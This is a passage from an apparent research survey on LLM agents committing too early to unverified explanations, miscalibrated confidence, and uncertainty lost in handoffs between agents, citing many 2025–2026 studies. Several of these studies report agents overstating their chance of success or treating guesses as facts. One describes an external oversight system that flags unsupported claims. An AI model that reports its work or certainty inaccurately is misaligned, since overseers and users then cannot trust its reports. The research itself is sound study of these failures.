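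Qwen3-Next changed course in 87% of runs after the irrelevant history and in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven of the other eight models changed course between 4 and 17 percentage points less often after the dead end (15 points for Claude Opus 5). MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect. In a separate test, attributing the earlier work to another assistant instead of the agent itself made no detectable difference, so an agent's attachment to its own choices probably isn't the reason. The prompt in the main test also told the agent to continue from where it had left off, which may have encouraged some models to stay on the same path.

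In another experiment, a user asked who had written a certain work and suggested the wrong person, but said they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. The suggestion measurably reduced the accuracy of six models, but not of Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy fell and how much less often the models found and opened a document supporting the right answer.

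| Model | Accuracy | Found in a search | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Luna tended to put the suggested name into its searches, and because the search tool matched keywords, it got back documents about that name. These searches could reflect a preference for confirming evidence or just a habit of copying words from the question. Qwen3-Next usually had the right document in its results but often didn't open it. The last three models opened the contrary evidence nearly as often as before but still did worse. After opening such a document, MiniMax gave a wrong answer containing the user's suggestion 45% of the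 time.

These results are weaker evidence about how agents treat their own guesses. Agents may have favoured the user's suggestion because it came from the user, which wasn't obviously unreasonable given that the documents supported the right and wrong answers equally. When agents instead stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Telling an agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis helped some models. Qwen3-Next opened contrary documents more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points although it opened hardly any more contrary documents, so it must have made better use of what it read. MiniMax's rate of opening contrary documents rose by 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

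The order of search results also affects which answer an agent gives. Xiao and Yu put a document supporting the wrong answer either just above or just below one supporting the right answer, and allowed three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. With the wrong document on top, nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer detectably more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt supplied all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable order effect. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the right document, but in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't open it. At least for Opus 5, the errors seem to come more from stopping too early than from misjudging the evidence.

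### How often later evidence overturns a commitment

In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often an agent commits to a claim too soon in ordinary research, which we can't learn from fictional collections. They tested Open Deep Research, an open-source agent that searches the web and writes reports, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They recorded each claim the agent accepted. They counted a commitment as premature if the agent later found strong contrary evidence in the same run and this evidence pushed the calculated support for the claim below 50%.

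By this measure, 31.7% of commitments were premature. The researchers ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and varied which one the agent started with. Starting with the least plausible belief instead of the most plausible raised the rate from 24.0% to 46.4%, and the final reports left out more of the findings they should have included.

A rate of 31.7% doesn't by itself mean that the agent was overconfident. A perfectly calibrated agent that accepted claims at 70% confidence would be wrong about 30% of the time, and this could be reasonable if it treated the claims as provisional. The rate also doesn't show how much evidence the agent had when it accepted a claim.

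The measure can also miss the worst cases. An agent that follows the organising committee to Meridian Analytics and never looks elsewhere collects no contrary evidence, so its commitment counts as sound. A more thorough agent that finds its own mistake scores worse. Since the software builds its record of claims and evidence automatically, errors in that record would also distort the count.

The researchers also planted evidence at the start of some runs. The agent adopted the planted position before finding any independent support on the web in 56% of runs where the evidence supported the proposition under study, and in 62% of runs where it contradicted the proposition. Abaskohi and colleagues designed their software mainly to block such commitments or roll them back after they fail.

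### Why stable behaviour is not evidence of premature commitment

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked in a model's activations for signs that it had settled on an explanation. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions, which it had to answer by searching for and retrieving documents. Half the questions were yes-or-no comparisons, and half needed at least two retrieval steps.

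At the fourth step of each run, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token, then calculated how similar these were between runs on the same question. They call this similarity "representational commitment" and reserve "premature commitment" for cases where settling early prevents a useful revision. They measured the stability of the agent's behaviour by the variation in the number of steps its ten runs took.

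Questions with more similar activations had less variable runs. The correlation was −0.35 across the 94 questions with enough data, so similarity accounted for about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation between questions. The same pattern appeared in two other models, and it was stronger when Llama answered a different set of questions.

Much of the original correlation probably comes from the documents the runs retrieved. Runs that retrieve the same pages have similar text in their contexts, so we would expect their activations and behaviour to be similar. Overlap in the retrieved pages predicted stability better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, the activations had no detectable relationship with stability. The correlation was −0.57 on the easy questions but only −0.02 on the hard ones.

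Similar activations also did not mean that the agent was right. The agent answered 62 questions correctly in at least 80% of runs. On another 21, it was right in at most 20% of runs and gave the same wrong answer in most runs. Average similarity was 0.90 in the first group and 0.93 in the second, with no significant difference.

The scoring may explain part of this overlap, because some of the answers marked wrong on the 21 questions may have been right but worded differently. Those questions come from an analysis that seems to have used a strict text match, under which the agent's accuracy was 70%. In a later experiment on 100 questions from the same collection, with a more lenient match, the unmodified agent scored 92% and was consistently wrong on only four.

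But even with perfect scoring, stability would not show whether an agent committed prematurely. A commitment is premature only if the agent could have found or used evidence that would have changed its conclusion. If the sales-report agent blames the time zone by step 4 in all ten runs, the cause may have been plain in the error log, in which case settling early saves time, or the agent may have made the same mistake every time. The agent might also settle on the time zone in five runs and the test data in the other five, without checking in any of them. Its conclusions would then look unstable even though it had committed too soon in every run. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction.

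They also tested the effect of telling an agent to commit to a strategy. After step 3, some runs received a prompt to choose a strategy, follow it through and not start over. Others received neutral text of the same length.

| Text added after step 3 | Variation in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

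Variation, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 28% lower with the instruction than with the neutral text. More than half of that gap arose because the neutral text seems to have made runs more variable than no added text did. Variation was 15% lower with the instruction than with no added text, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction didn't improve accuracy, and the agent still failed the four questions it had consistently got wrong. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction as a general fix because it can reinforce a mistaken interpretation.

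### Explanations that survive correction

*Let It Go*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is about research agents that settle on a wrong explanation and don't recover when someone corrects them. It describes "narrative lock-in", in which an agent mistakes a fluent and self-consistent explanation for established fact. The explanation becomes part of the agent's working record of the task and influences how the agent interprets new evidence, plans and acts.

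The time-zone guess could become such an explanation. If the server uses the wrong time zone, the export could run on the wrong day, giving the report the wrong date and making the test fail. This sounds complete, but bad test data would explain the failure just as well.

According to the paper's abstract, user corrections, separate critic modules and the agent's own reflection often fail because they may inherit the same false premise. Gemini's Pokémon critic had this problem when it read the same goals and summaries as the player. A user, by contrast, can bring in new information, but the correction might still fail if the agent fits it into its existing explanation and writes another time-zone fix.

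The researchers tried to trigger lock-in under controlled conditions in eight task domains with four models. They also built Nexus, an oversight system that runs outside the agent and has three parts:

- an Observer that logs what the agent actually did
- a WorldMap that keeps a structured record of the state of the task
- a Mentor that looks for claims the evidence doesn't support and intervenes when it finds one

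In the sales-report case, the log would show four edited files and no test run under the correct time zone. The Mentor could then challenge the claim that the time zone was the cause, even without knowing the right answer. A log is less useful when the agent has gathered real but one-sided evidence, because a document supports every claim that led the agent to Meridian Analytics.

The abstract calls the results preliminary. It reports that lock-in is reproducible and that Nexus can reduce the time agents spend on a wrong path and improve recovery, but it gives no figures for either effect. It also does not explain how the researchers induced the false explanations or how often corrections failed. The full paper does not appear to be publicly available, so the abstract is better evidence that lock-in exists than of how common it is.

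### What failure labels can and can't count

Several groups of researchers have sorted agents' failures by cause, which might show how common premature commitment is outside experiments designed to provoke it. Wang and colleagues included "false assumption" as a category. Of their 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, 1,995 failed, and a language model labelled the causes. On web tasks, it attributed 1.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 5.4% of Claude's to false assumptions. On database tasks, the figure was 7.5%, about four of 53 failures.

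Two experts labelled 40 failed runs to check the labels. Their agreement with each other was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with one expert was 0.84. But at the rates above, 40 runs would contain only about one to three false assumptions, so the check provides little evidence about that category.

The study's total of 27.5% for false assumptions, forgotten instructions and memory limits is also doubtful, because the separate figures for the two models imply a total of about 15%.

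Wang and colleagues define a false assumption broadly, as a premise that the agent treats as true without verifying it. They also describe how an agent can read later results as confirmation of such a premise. But for the short example trajectories in the paper, they use a narrower rule, under which the agent must have made up missing information or claimed something it had not seen. In one example, an agent that has to count customer reviews opens a report organised by product, sees "126 records found" and answers 126. The label would be the same whether the agent was certain that this was the number of reviews or had doubts and answered anyway.

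The paper puts other unchecked conclusions in different categories. In its examples, building on a silently failed command as though it had worked counts as an accumulation of earlier errors, and overlooking an explicit error message counts as a failure to notice the state of the environment. The false-assumption figures therefore probably leave out many cases in which an agent treated a guess as a fact.

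In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had experts annotate all 200 failed trajectories. Of these, 100 came from household tasks in ALFWorld, 50 from GAIA's research questions and 50 from WebShop's simulated shopping. Their error categories cover memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. Two types of reflection error, misjudging progress and misinterpreting the outcome of an action, come close to premature commitment. An agent that wrongly concludes a command has worked would fit the second. Neither label distinguishes an agent that misread clear evidence from one that stopped doubting its reading of ambiguous evidence.

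Zhu and colleagues also built a tool that finds the root error behind a failure and gives the agent feedback about it. *AgentDebug*, the conference version of the work, reports that this raised task success by a relative 26%. Finding the root error is useful for repair, even when the label doesn't record how confident the agent was.

Other classification schemes have the same gap. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists ten types of failure, including missing context, repeated steps and stopping too early, but has no category for a tentative conclusion that the agent treats as certain. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces 115 failures annotated by hand and a tool that looks for the first step from which the agent could not recover. The tool checks each step against rules drawn from tool specifications and company policies, and an agent could pursue the wrong explanation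 for a long time without breaking any of those rules.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses a check with a similar limitation. A language model compares the agent's intended action with the tool it used. An agent that intends to look up Ilsa Kalvane and does so passes the check, even though it is researching the wrong person.

All these collections of labels also describe failures, so they leave out runs in which an agent committed too soon but happened to be right. To count premature commitments properly, annotators would have to examine successful runs too and record, for each conclusion the agent relied on, what evidence it had at that step, how confident it said it was, and whether it could easily have checked the conclusion.

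## Whether agents know they are unsure, and act on it

An agent's confidence is informative only if it tends to be higher when the agent is right, and it prevents mistakes only if the agent behaves differently when unsure. Some tests of whether confidence tracks accuracy use tasks with budgets of 50 steps or more, but tests of whether agents act on their confidence mostly use single decisions.

### Four ways to estimate confidence

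Researchers can estimate an agent's confidence from:

- token probabilities, or how likely the model considered each token it wrote
- stated confidence, which the agent gives when asked
- agreement across samples, or how often repeated attempts give the same answer
- internal readings, which a probe extracts from the model's activations

Token probabilities require no extra computation, but many companies don't provide them for their best models. A low probability can also reflect doubt about wording, such as a choice between "setting" and "configuration", rather than doubt about the claim. When Oh and colleagues averaged token probabilities over whole customer-service runs, the AUROC for predicting failure was between 0.469 and 0.645, about as poor as for stated confidence.

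An average can hide one very uncertain step. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) therefore calculated 48 features of each run, such as how the probabilities changed between steps and how low they were at the start and end, and trained a simple statistical model on them to predict success. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.593 for stated confidence, and the Brier score improved from 0.523 to 0.213.

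On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the Brier score improved from 0.531 to 0.090, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement in Brier score probably came from lowering every confidence estimate, because agents usually fail this exam. The method also needs labelled runs from similar tasks. After training on one set of multiple-choice questions, its confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was off by about 50 percentage points on average, compared with 3 after training on the exam itself.

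Checking for agreement across samples takes too much computation for most long tasks. Taking five samples at each of 50 steps requires 250 generations. Lin and colleagues add that repeating a whole run may be impossible if the agent sends messages or deletes files, because the first run has changed the environment. They left this method out of their experiments, so its value on long tasks is still largely untested.

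Models' internal activations were the best predictor of success in a comparison on short programming tasks. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) ran three small open models for up to ten turns per task. The researchers took the activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the complete run, and trained a probe to predict whether the run would succeed. The probe had an AUROC between 0.650 and 0.842 and beat the whole-run token features in eight of nine comparisons. Because it used complete runs, these results provide little evidence about whether it could spot trouble halfway through.

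A probe that detects errors may not predict their effects. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) planted a wrong answer early in arithmetic problems of two to four steps, which models solved without tools. In small models, a probe could distinguish problems with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it took only two values, with about the same error rate at each. Telling a model to recheck its work whenever the probe flagged an error spoiled correct solutions about as often as it fixed wrong ones.

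### Predicted and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to predict success on 100 difficult software tasks. Each prediction came from a separate instance of the model that did the task. When predicting before the task, this instance could read the code but not run it. When predicting afterwards, it could also read the finished patch. In another version, it was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

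| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Predicting the model's actual success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The predictions made after the task were worse, at 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Even the bug-hunting versions did worse than the constant forecast.

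Seeing the patch did not help the models tell working patches from failed ones. AUROC was slightly lower after the task than before it for all three models, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from what made the task hard. In one case, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would have to know the exact name of a Chromium browser setting. After reading a patch that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

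Looking for bugs made the models less confident in the patches, but GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount on good and bad ones. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on bad patches, although that difference could be due to chance. The reviewers could not run tests, so an agent that runs tests on its own patch may do better.

The predictions made during the task show that an average estimate can match the true success rate even when the model can barely tell which runs will succeed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, passing the true rate of 27% between the last two. It had become less confident about successful and failing runs alike, and its AUROC was 0.52 at both of those points, where 0.5 is chance.

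Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in several Claude models. They gave agents up to 70 tool calls per software task and asked them to predict their success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models tested predicted their success significantly better at the end than at the first step. The difference may come from the models, but Barkan and colleagues also asked the working agent about itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second instance to look for signs of confusion in the working agent's transcript.

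*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that required them to act in an environment. The models' early forecasts were close to complete success, then fell towards the actual result. Their judgements afterwards were more accurate but also more confident, and their confidence was still off by 9% to 35% on average.

### A step counter as the rival

Lin and colleagues had agents state, at every step, the probability that they would eventually succeed. They compared these predictions with those of a formula whose only input is the number of steps taken so far. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions by looking up documents, with a limit of six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did simulated household chores, with a limit of 50 steps.

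| Model and task | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step count | Brier, stated | Brier, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

On the long tasks, the step counter was the best method available during a run, and stated confidence was the worst. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means it was usually more confident in the runs that failed. On the short question-answering task, neither method was clearly better for Qwen. For Gemini, stated confidence predicted failures better than the step counter, but the stated probabilities were much too high.

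The step count helps predict success on the chores because successful runs finish early, so an agent still working at step 45 will probably fail. The agents' predictions did not account for this enough. During the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of success by 42 percentage points and Llama by 83. Early in the run, Qwen underestimated its chance by 12 points, so an average over all steps would hide much of the later overestimation.

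The step counter had one advantage in this comparison, because Lin and colleagues fitted its formula to completed runs. When they adjusted the stated probabilities in the same way, calibration improved greatly, but AUROC on the chores was still only 0.549 for Qwen and 0.498 for Llama. The adjustment corrected the overall level of confidence, but the probabilities remained close to chance at identifying which runs were likely to fail.

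They also asked how confident the agents were in each action. At the first mistake, which came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, average confidence in the action was about 85%. Llama was probably about as confident as usual, since about 96% of its steps were correct and its stated confidence was 11 to 13 points below that. Both agents undid the damage in about six out of ten of these runs but completed the task in no more than one in ten, because by then they had used too many steps.

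A developer can use a step counter to see that the sales-report agent is taking too long, but the count doesn't show that the agent should recheck the time zone. Most of these studies measure confidence that the whole task will succeed, which is easy to score. To decide what to check, an agent needs a confidence estimate for each intermediate conclusion, and the 85% figure suggests that asking for one may not be enough.

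### Decisions that follow stated confidence

An accurate estimate of success is useful only if it affects the agent's choices. Barkan and colleagues found some evidence that models do act on their estimates. They offered models nine coding jobs in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The decisions were broadly consistent with the estimates. Models lost money because they overestimated their chance of success, rather than because they ignored their estimates.

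This is weaker evidence than it might appear, because Barkan and colleagues judged consistency using an attitude to risk that they inferred from each model's own choices, so they could count quite different behaviour as rational. After several jobs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer offers, although its stated chance of success had fallen only a little. They interpret this as caution about losses, but it also shows that a model's actions can change much more than its stated chance of success.

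### Forecasting the unpredictable

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, studied the same gap in a setting where more confidence is never justified. Twelve models played an analyst whose client asks whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or tell the client that nobody can reliably predict the answer. Aggarwal used 40 cases, balanced between rises and falls, and varied the data in the prompt.

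| Data shown | Models that gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Current price and one earlier price | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel raised the rate of forecasting by about 48 percentage points, but the forecasts moved only slightly further from 50%, from an average distance of 4.7 points without data to 7.7 with the full panel. They also scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.25. The models could read the panel. In a related test on cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, they answered almost every question that the data could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, and 99.9% of those answers were correct.

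Aggarwal then ran a test on 24 market events that replaced the data with real figures from another date. Models gave a forecast 24.5% of the time with a short panel of correct figures, 37.6% with a full panel of correct figures, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every figure was from the wrong date. Aggarwal concludes that models respond to how professional the evidence looks instead of its content.

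The response to the fabricated panel doesn't establish a mistake by itself. The panel came from the same asset and contained no visible contradiction, so even a model that used evidence perfectly could not distinguish it from a true panel and would react to both in the same way. True panels also raised the rate, although they could not predict the price either, and that is better evidence of a mistake.

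The average also combines very different models. In the fabricated-data test, three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave a forecast 4% of the time with the short panel, 63% with the full one, and 71% when the full panel's indicators came from another date. Three other models gave a forecast nearly every time, and four never did, though one of those four mostly produced unreadable output. The Claude models behaved differently on the other set of questions, where Haiku 4.5 never gave a forecast and Opus 4.8 gave one 86% of the time.

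### Did the models act as if they had no doubt?

Aggarwal counts any forecast as a commitment, even when a model tells its client "57%", which expresses a lot of doubt. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. The main result therefore shows that the models were too willing to offer an opinion, not that they regarded it as a fact.

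The small change in stated probability is also hard to interpret. The prompt called for a probability only if the model chose to forecast, so the comparison seems to rest on about 31 forecasts without data and 258 with the full panel. The probabilities that models would have given had they not declined are unknown.

Models' answers did track their behaviour when Aggarwal asked, in a test on cryptocurrencies, how much of an advantage they thought they had in predicting the price. As the number of indicators rose from zero to seven, the average answer rose from 2.0 to 14.1, and the share of models giving a forecast rose from 0% to 50%. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit. The probability a model gives for a price rise is different from its confidence, because it can be very sure that the right probability is 50%.

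Still, the models had useful information that they did not fully use. On a mixed set of questions, a simple cut-off on their stated advantage separated answerable from unanswerable ones with 84% accuracy, while their own decisions to answer or decline were right 68% of the time, or 74% if web searches don't count as errors.

### Asking first whether anyone can know

Aggarwal removed most of the problem with a short instruction that told the models to decide whether anyone could know the answer before choosing what to do. With the full panel, the share that gave a forecast fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%, so the extra text was not the main reason for the drop.

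The models wrote that nobody could know the answer to 90% of the full-panel questions, and then gave a forecast on fewer than 1% of those. Almost all the remaining forecasts therefore came from questions that a model had wrongly judged to be predictable.

The order of the text may explain this. In the snowballing experiments, models that began with a wrong "No" then defended it. Here the same tendency to stay consistent would help the user, because "nobody can know this" comes before the decision. If that is right, an agent should state what it has not verified before it chooses an action, since a confidence score added afterwards cannot influence the choice.

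### Training a small model to hold back

Aggarwal also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Some unpredictable cases came with an impressive but useless panel of data. In other cases, the panel did settle the question, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw one. On the original 40 share-price cases, the trained model never gave a forecast, whatever data it saw, but it still answered all the questions that the data could settle.

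A model could pass this test by declining every question about the future. Aggarwal checked for this with answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as whether a die already rolled and covered shows a six. The trained model declined none of the 48 questions about the future and all 54 about the present.

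Whether the model declined to forecast depended on the prompt format. When the required format left no space for reasoning, several versions of the model stopped declining, though most of them asked for a web search instead of giving a forecast. Accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%. One version, trained on 516 cases, gave a forecast on all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies and weather, with probabilities that were on average 18.5 percentage points from 50%.

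Aggarwal attributes the failures to a lack of room to reason. That explanation is incomplete, because the prompt for the share-price cases asked for one sentence of reasoning after the decision, too late to affect it. The prompts also differed in other ways.

Training also made the model's stated confidence less accurate. Every correct answer in the training data carried a probability of either 10% or 90%. In the restrictive format, the model's stated confidence on answerable questions averaged 84%, but it was right 57% of the time. The model had learned when to hold back but not how to state its confidence accurately, which suggests that developers have to train and test these skills separately.

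### Rules that do not rely on the agent's restraint

Asking an agent for a confidence score is not enough if the agent can report doubt and go ahead anyway. The scaffold could enforce a threshold, for example by blocking any edit to the time-zone code until the agent is 90% sure of the cause. This would stop an agent from acting when its score is low, but it would not stop an agent whose score is too high. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a rule that accepted every patch with a predicted success of 70% or more would have approved 72% of the failed patches when the predictions followed an ordinary review, and 45% when they followed a search for bugs.

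Requiring evidence avoids this weakness. The scaffold could make the sales-report agent run the failing test under the correct time zone before it edits any files, however confident it says it is. This is possible because most doubts in an agent's work can be checked, unlike those in Aggarwal's test, such as next week's share price. One command can often show why a test failed, so the agent should check instead of declining.

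Aggarwal's models also made one decision each and did no later work that depended on it. On a long task, the forecast would stay in the context as a premise for later steps, and a summary could omit its "57%". Aggarwal leaves it to future research to test whether one unjustified commitment might spread through an agent's later work.

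## Passing results from one agent to another

Many systems divide a task among several agents. One might plan the work, another search for evidence, and a third write the answer. Each passes its result to the next, which researchers call a handoff. The receiving agent often gets the result without the reasoning behind it, so it may have even less information about how uncertain the result is than an agent reading a summary it wrote itself.

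### When a near-tie looks like a confident choice

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the most probable query both times, so the search tool receives the same text, with no indication that the second choice was nearly a three-way tie.

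The same thing could happen if one agent diagnosed the sales-report failure and another repaired it. The diagnosing agent would send "cause: time-zone setting" whether it was 52% or 98% sure. If a wrong repair again wastes 40 minutes and a check takes one minute, the repairing agent should check the diagnosis at 52% but not at 98%, and it can't tell from the message how sure the diagnosing agent was.

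Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering. The receiving agent gets a doubtful decision as a complete, correctly formatted message and trusts it more than it should. In one of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the sending agent passes on only that Zimmer wrote the music and was born in Germany, so the next agent has no reason to suspect that the question was ambiguous.

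A near-tie can be harmless, though. If three queries would all find the right page, an agent might give each a probability of about a third. The receiver needs an estimate of how likely the result is to be wrong, and a near-tie in the sender's probabilities is only a rough guide to that.

### What the experiments measured

Shi and colleagues tested several models and found that all of them were less overconfident in another component's output when given a signal of how uncertain that output was. The paper shows the size of the reductions only in a chart, and neither the main text nor the appendix explains how the researchers measured overconfidence or what the signal contained. The result is therefore weak evidence for how much such a signal would help.

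In a second experiment, Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, searched the web to answer questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. It answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and labelled a question as high-uncertainty if its answers were spread over many groups. They then tested how well a receiver could identify these questions from what the sender passed on.

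| Sent along with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| A single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The model's activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. A related analysis classed about 79% of its 600 questions as high-uncertainty. If the same cut-off applied here, a receiver that always guessed "high" would have been about as accurate as one that read the description in words.

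Shi and colleagues conclude that activations preserve information about the sender's uncertainty that a score loses. But in this experiment the receiver only had to estimate how uncertain the sender had been. The sender could have made that estimate from its own activations and passed on the number, and the receiver would have done just as well. So the experiment shows that the score they used was poor, but doesn't show that a better one would fail.

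The labels also measure how consistent the answers were, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. Because the receiver only had to classify questions, the experiment provides no evidence about whether an agent would act more carefully after learning of the uncertainty.

### Could the receiver judge the risk for itself?

Shi and colleagues argue that a receiver can't make up for the missing information by estimating the risk from the message. If the receiver sees only the query, its estimate must be the same whether the sender's probability was 0.95 or 0.36, because the query is the same in both cases.

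This is correct, but the receiving agent usually has more information than the message contains. The agent that reads the search results may notice that they are irrelevant to the user's question. The agent repairing the sales report can run the failing test under the correct time zone, which would catch even a mistake the diagnosing agent was sure about. Shi and colleagues accept that such checks are useful and often necessary.

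The sender's doubts are most useful when checking takes a lot of work. They can help the receiver decide which of 30 inherited conclusions to check first. If the sender noted that bad test data was the main alternative explanation, the receiver would know to examine that data.

### Measuring inherited uncertainty

Other researchers have tried to calculate how much uncertainty a step inherits from earlier ones. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty about the decision at step *t* into two parts:

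H(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*) = H(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*) + Σ<sub>i&lt;t</sub> I(*y*<sub>t</sub>; *y*<sub>i</sub> | *y*<sub>i+1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*)

Here *x* is the task, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the decision at step *t*, and H is entropy. The first term on the right is the intrinsic uncertainty, which remains once all the earlier decisions are known. The sum is the extrinsic, or inherited, uncertainty. Each I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one decision reduces uncertainty about another.

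Suppose the sales-report agent would blame the time zone in half of its possible runs and the test data in the other half, and would then always open the file that matches its diagnosis. Once it has made a diagnosis, it has no doubt about which file to open, so the intrinsic uncertainty at that step is zero. Across all its possible runs, however, it opens each file half the time, so the choice of file has an entropy of one bit, all inherited from the diagnosis. A confidence estimate made only at the second step would miss this inherited uncertainty.

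UProp estimates the inherited uncertainty by sampling, because calculating it exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might take. By default, it samples ten runs, with ten alternative decisions at each step. Its estimate for a step is higher when the alternatives at earlier steps differed more from the decisions the agent took. It measures these differences by comparing the text of the decisions, so it may overestimate the uncertainty when an agent words the same decision in several ways.

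Duan and colleagues tested five models. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best method that averaged each step's own uncertainty. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593.

Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points. This drop probably exaggerates the inherited part's value, because for four of the five models the reduced version did worse than a plain average of the same kind of step uncertainty, which doesn't include an inherited part either. The full method beat that average by only 2.3 points.

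Duan and colleagues also report that inherited uncertainty makes up most of the total after the first few steps. This is partly because the formula adds another inherited term for each earlier step.

### Giving some steps more weight

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainty of all the steps in a run into one number, giving more weight to steps where the agent seems to be going wrong. If *U*<sub>i</sub> is the uncertainty of step *i*, based on token probabilities, and *W*<sub>i</sub> is its weight, the total for *N* steps is:

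*U* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*W*<sub>i</sub>*U*<sub>i</sub>)²]

If two steps each have an uncertainty of 0.2 and a weight of 1, the total uncertainty is 0.2. Raising the second step's weight to 3 increases the total to 0.45, even though the model's confidence in its words has not fallen.

The conference version, *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), bases the weights on two distances. Inquiry drift is how far the agent has moved from the original question, and the inference gap is how poorly its reasoning fits what it observed. In one example, an agent is asked whether coffee helps people lose weight. It checks whether commercial diet programmes recommend coffee, finds that some do, and concludes that coffee must work. Its token probabilities show little uncertainty at any step, but the drift is high by the fourth step, which raises the total.

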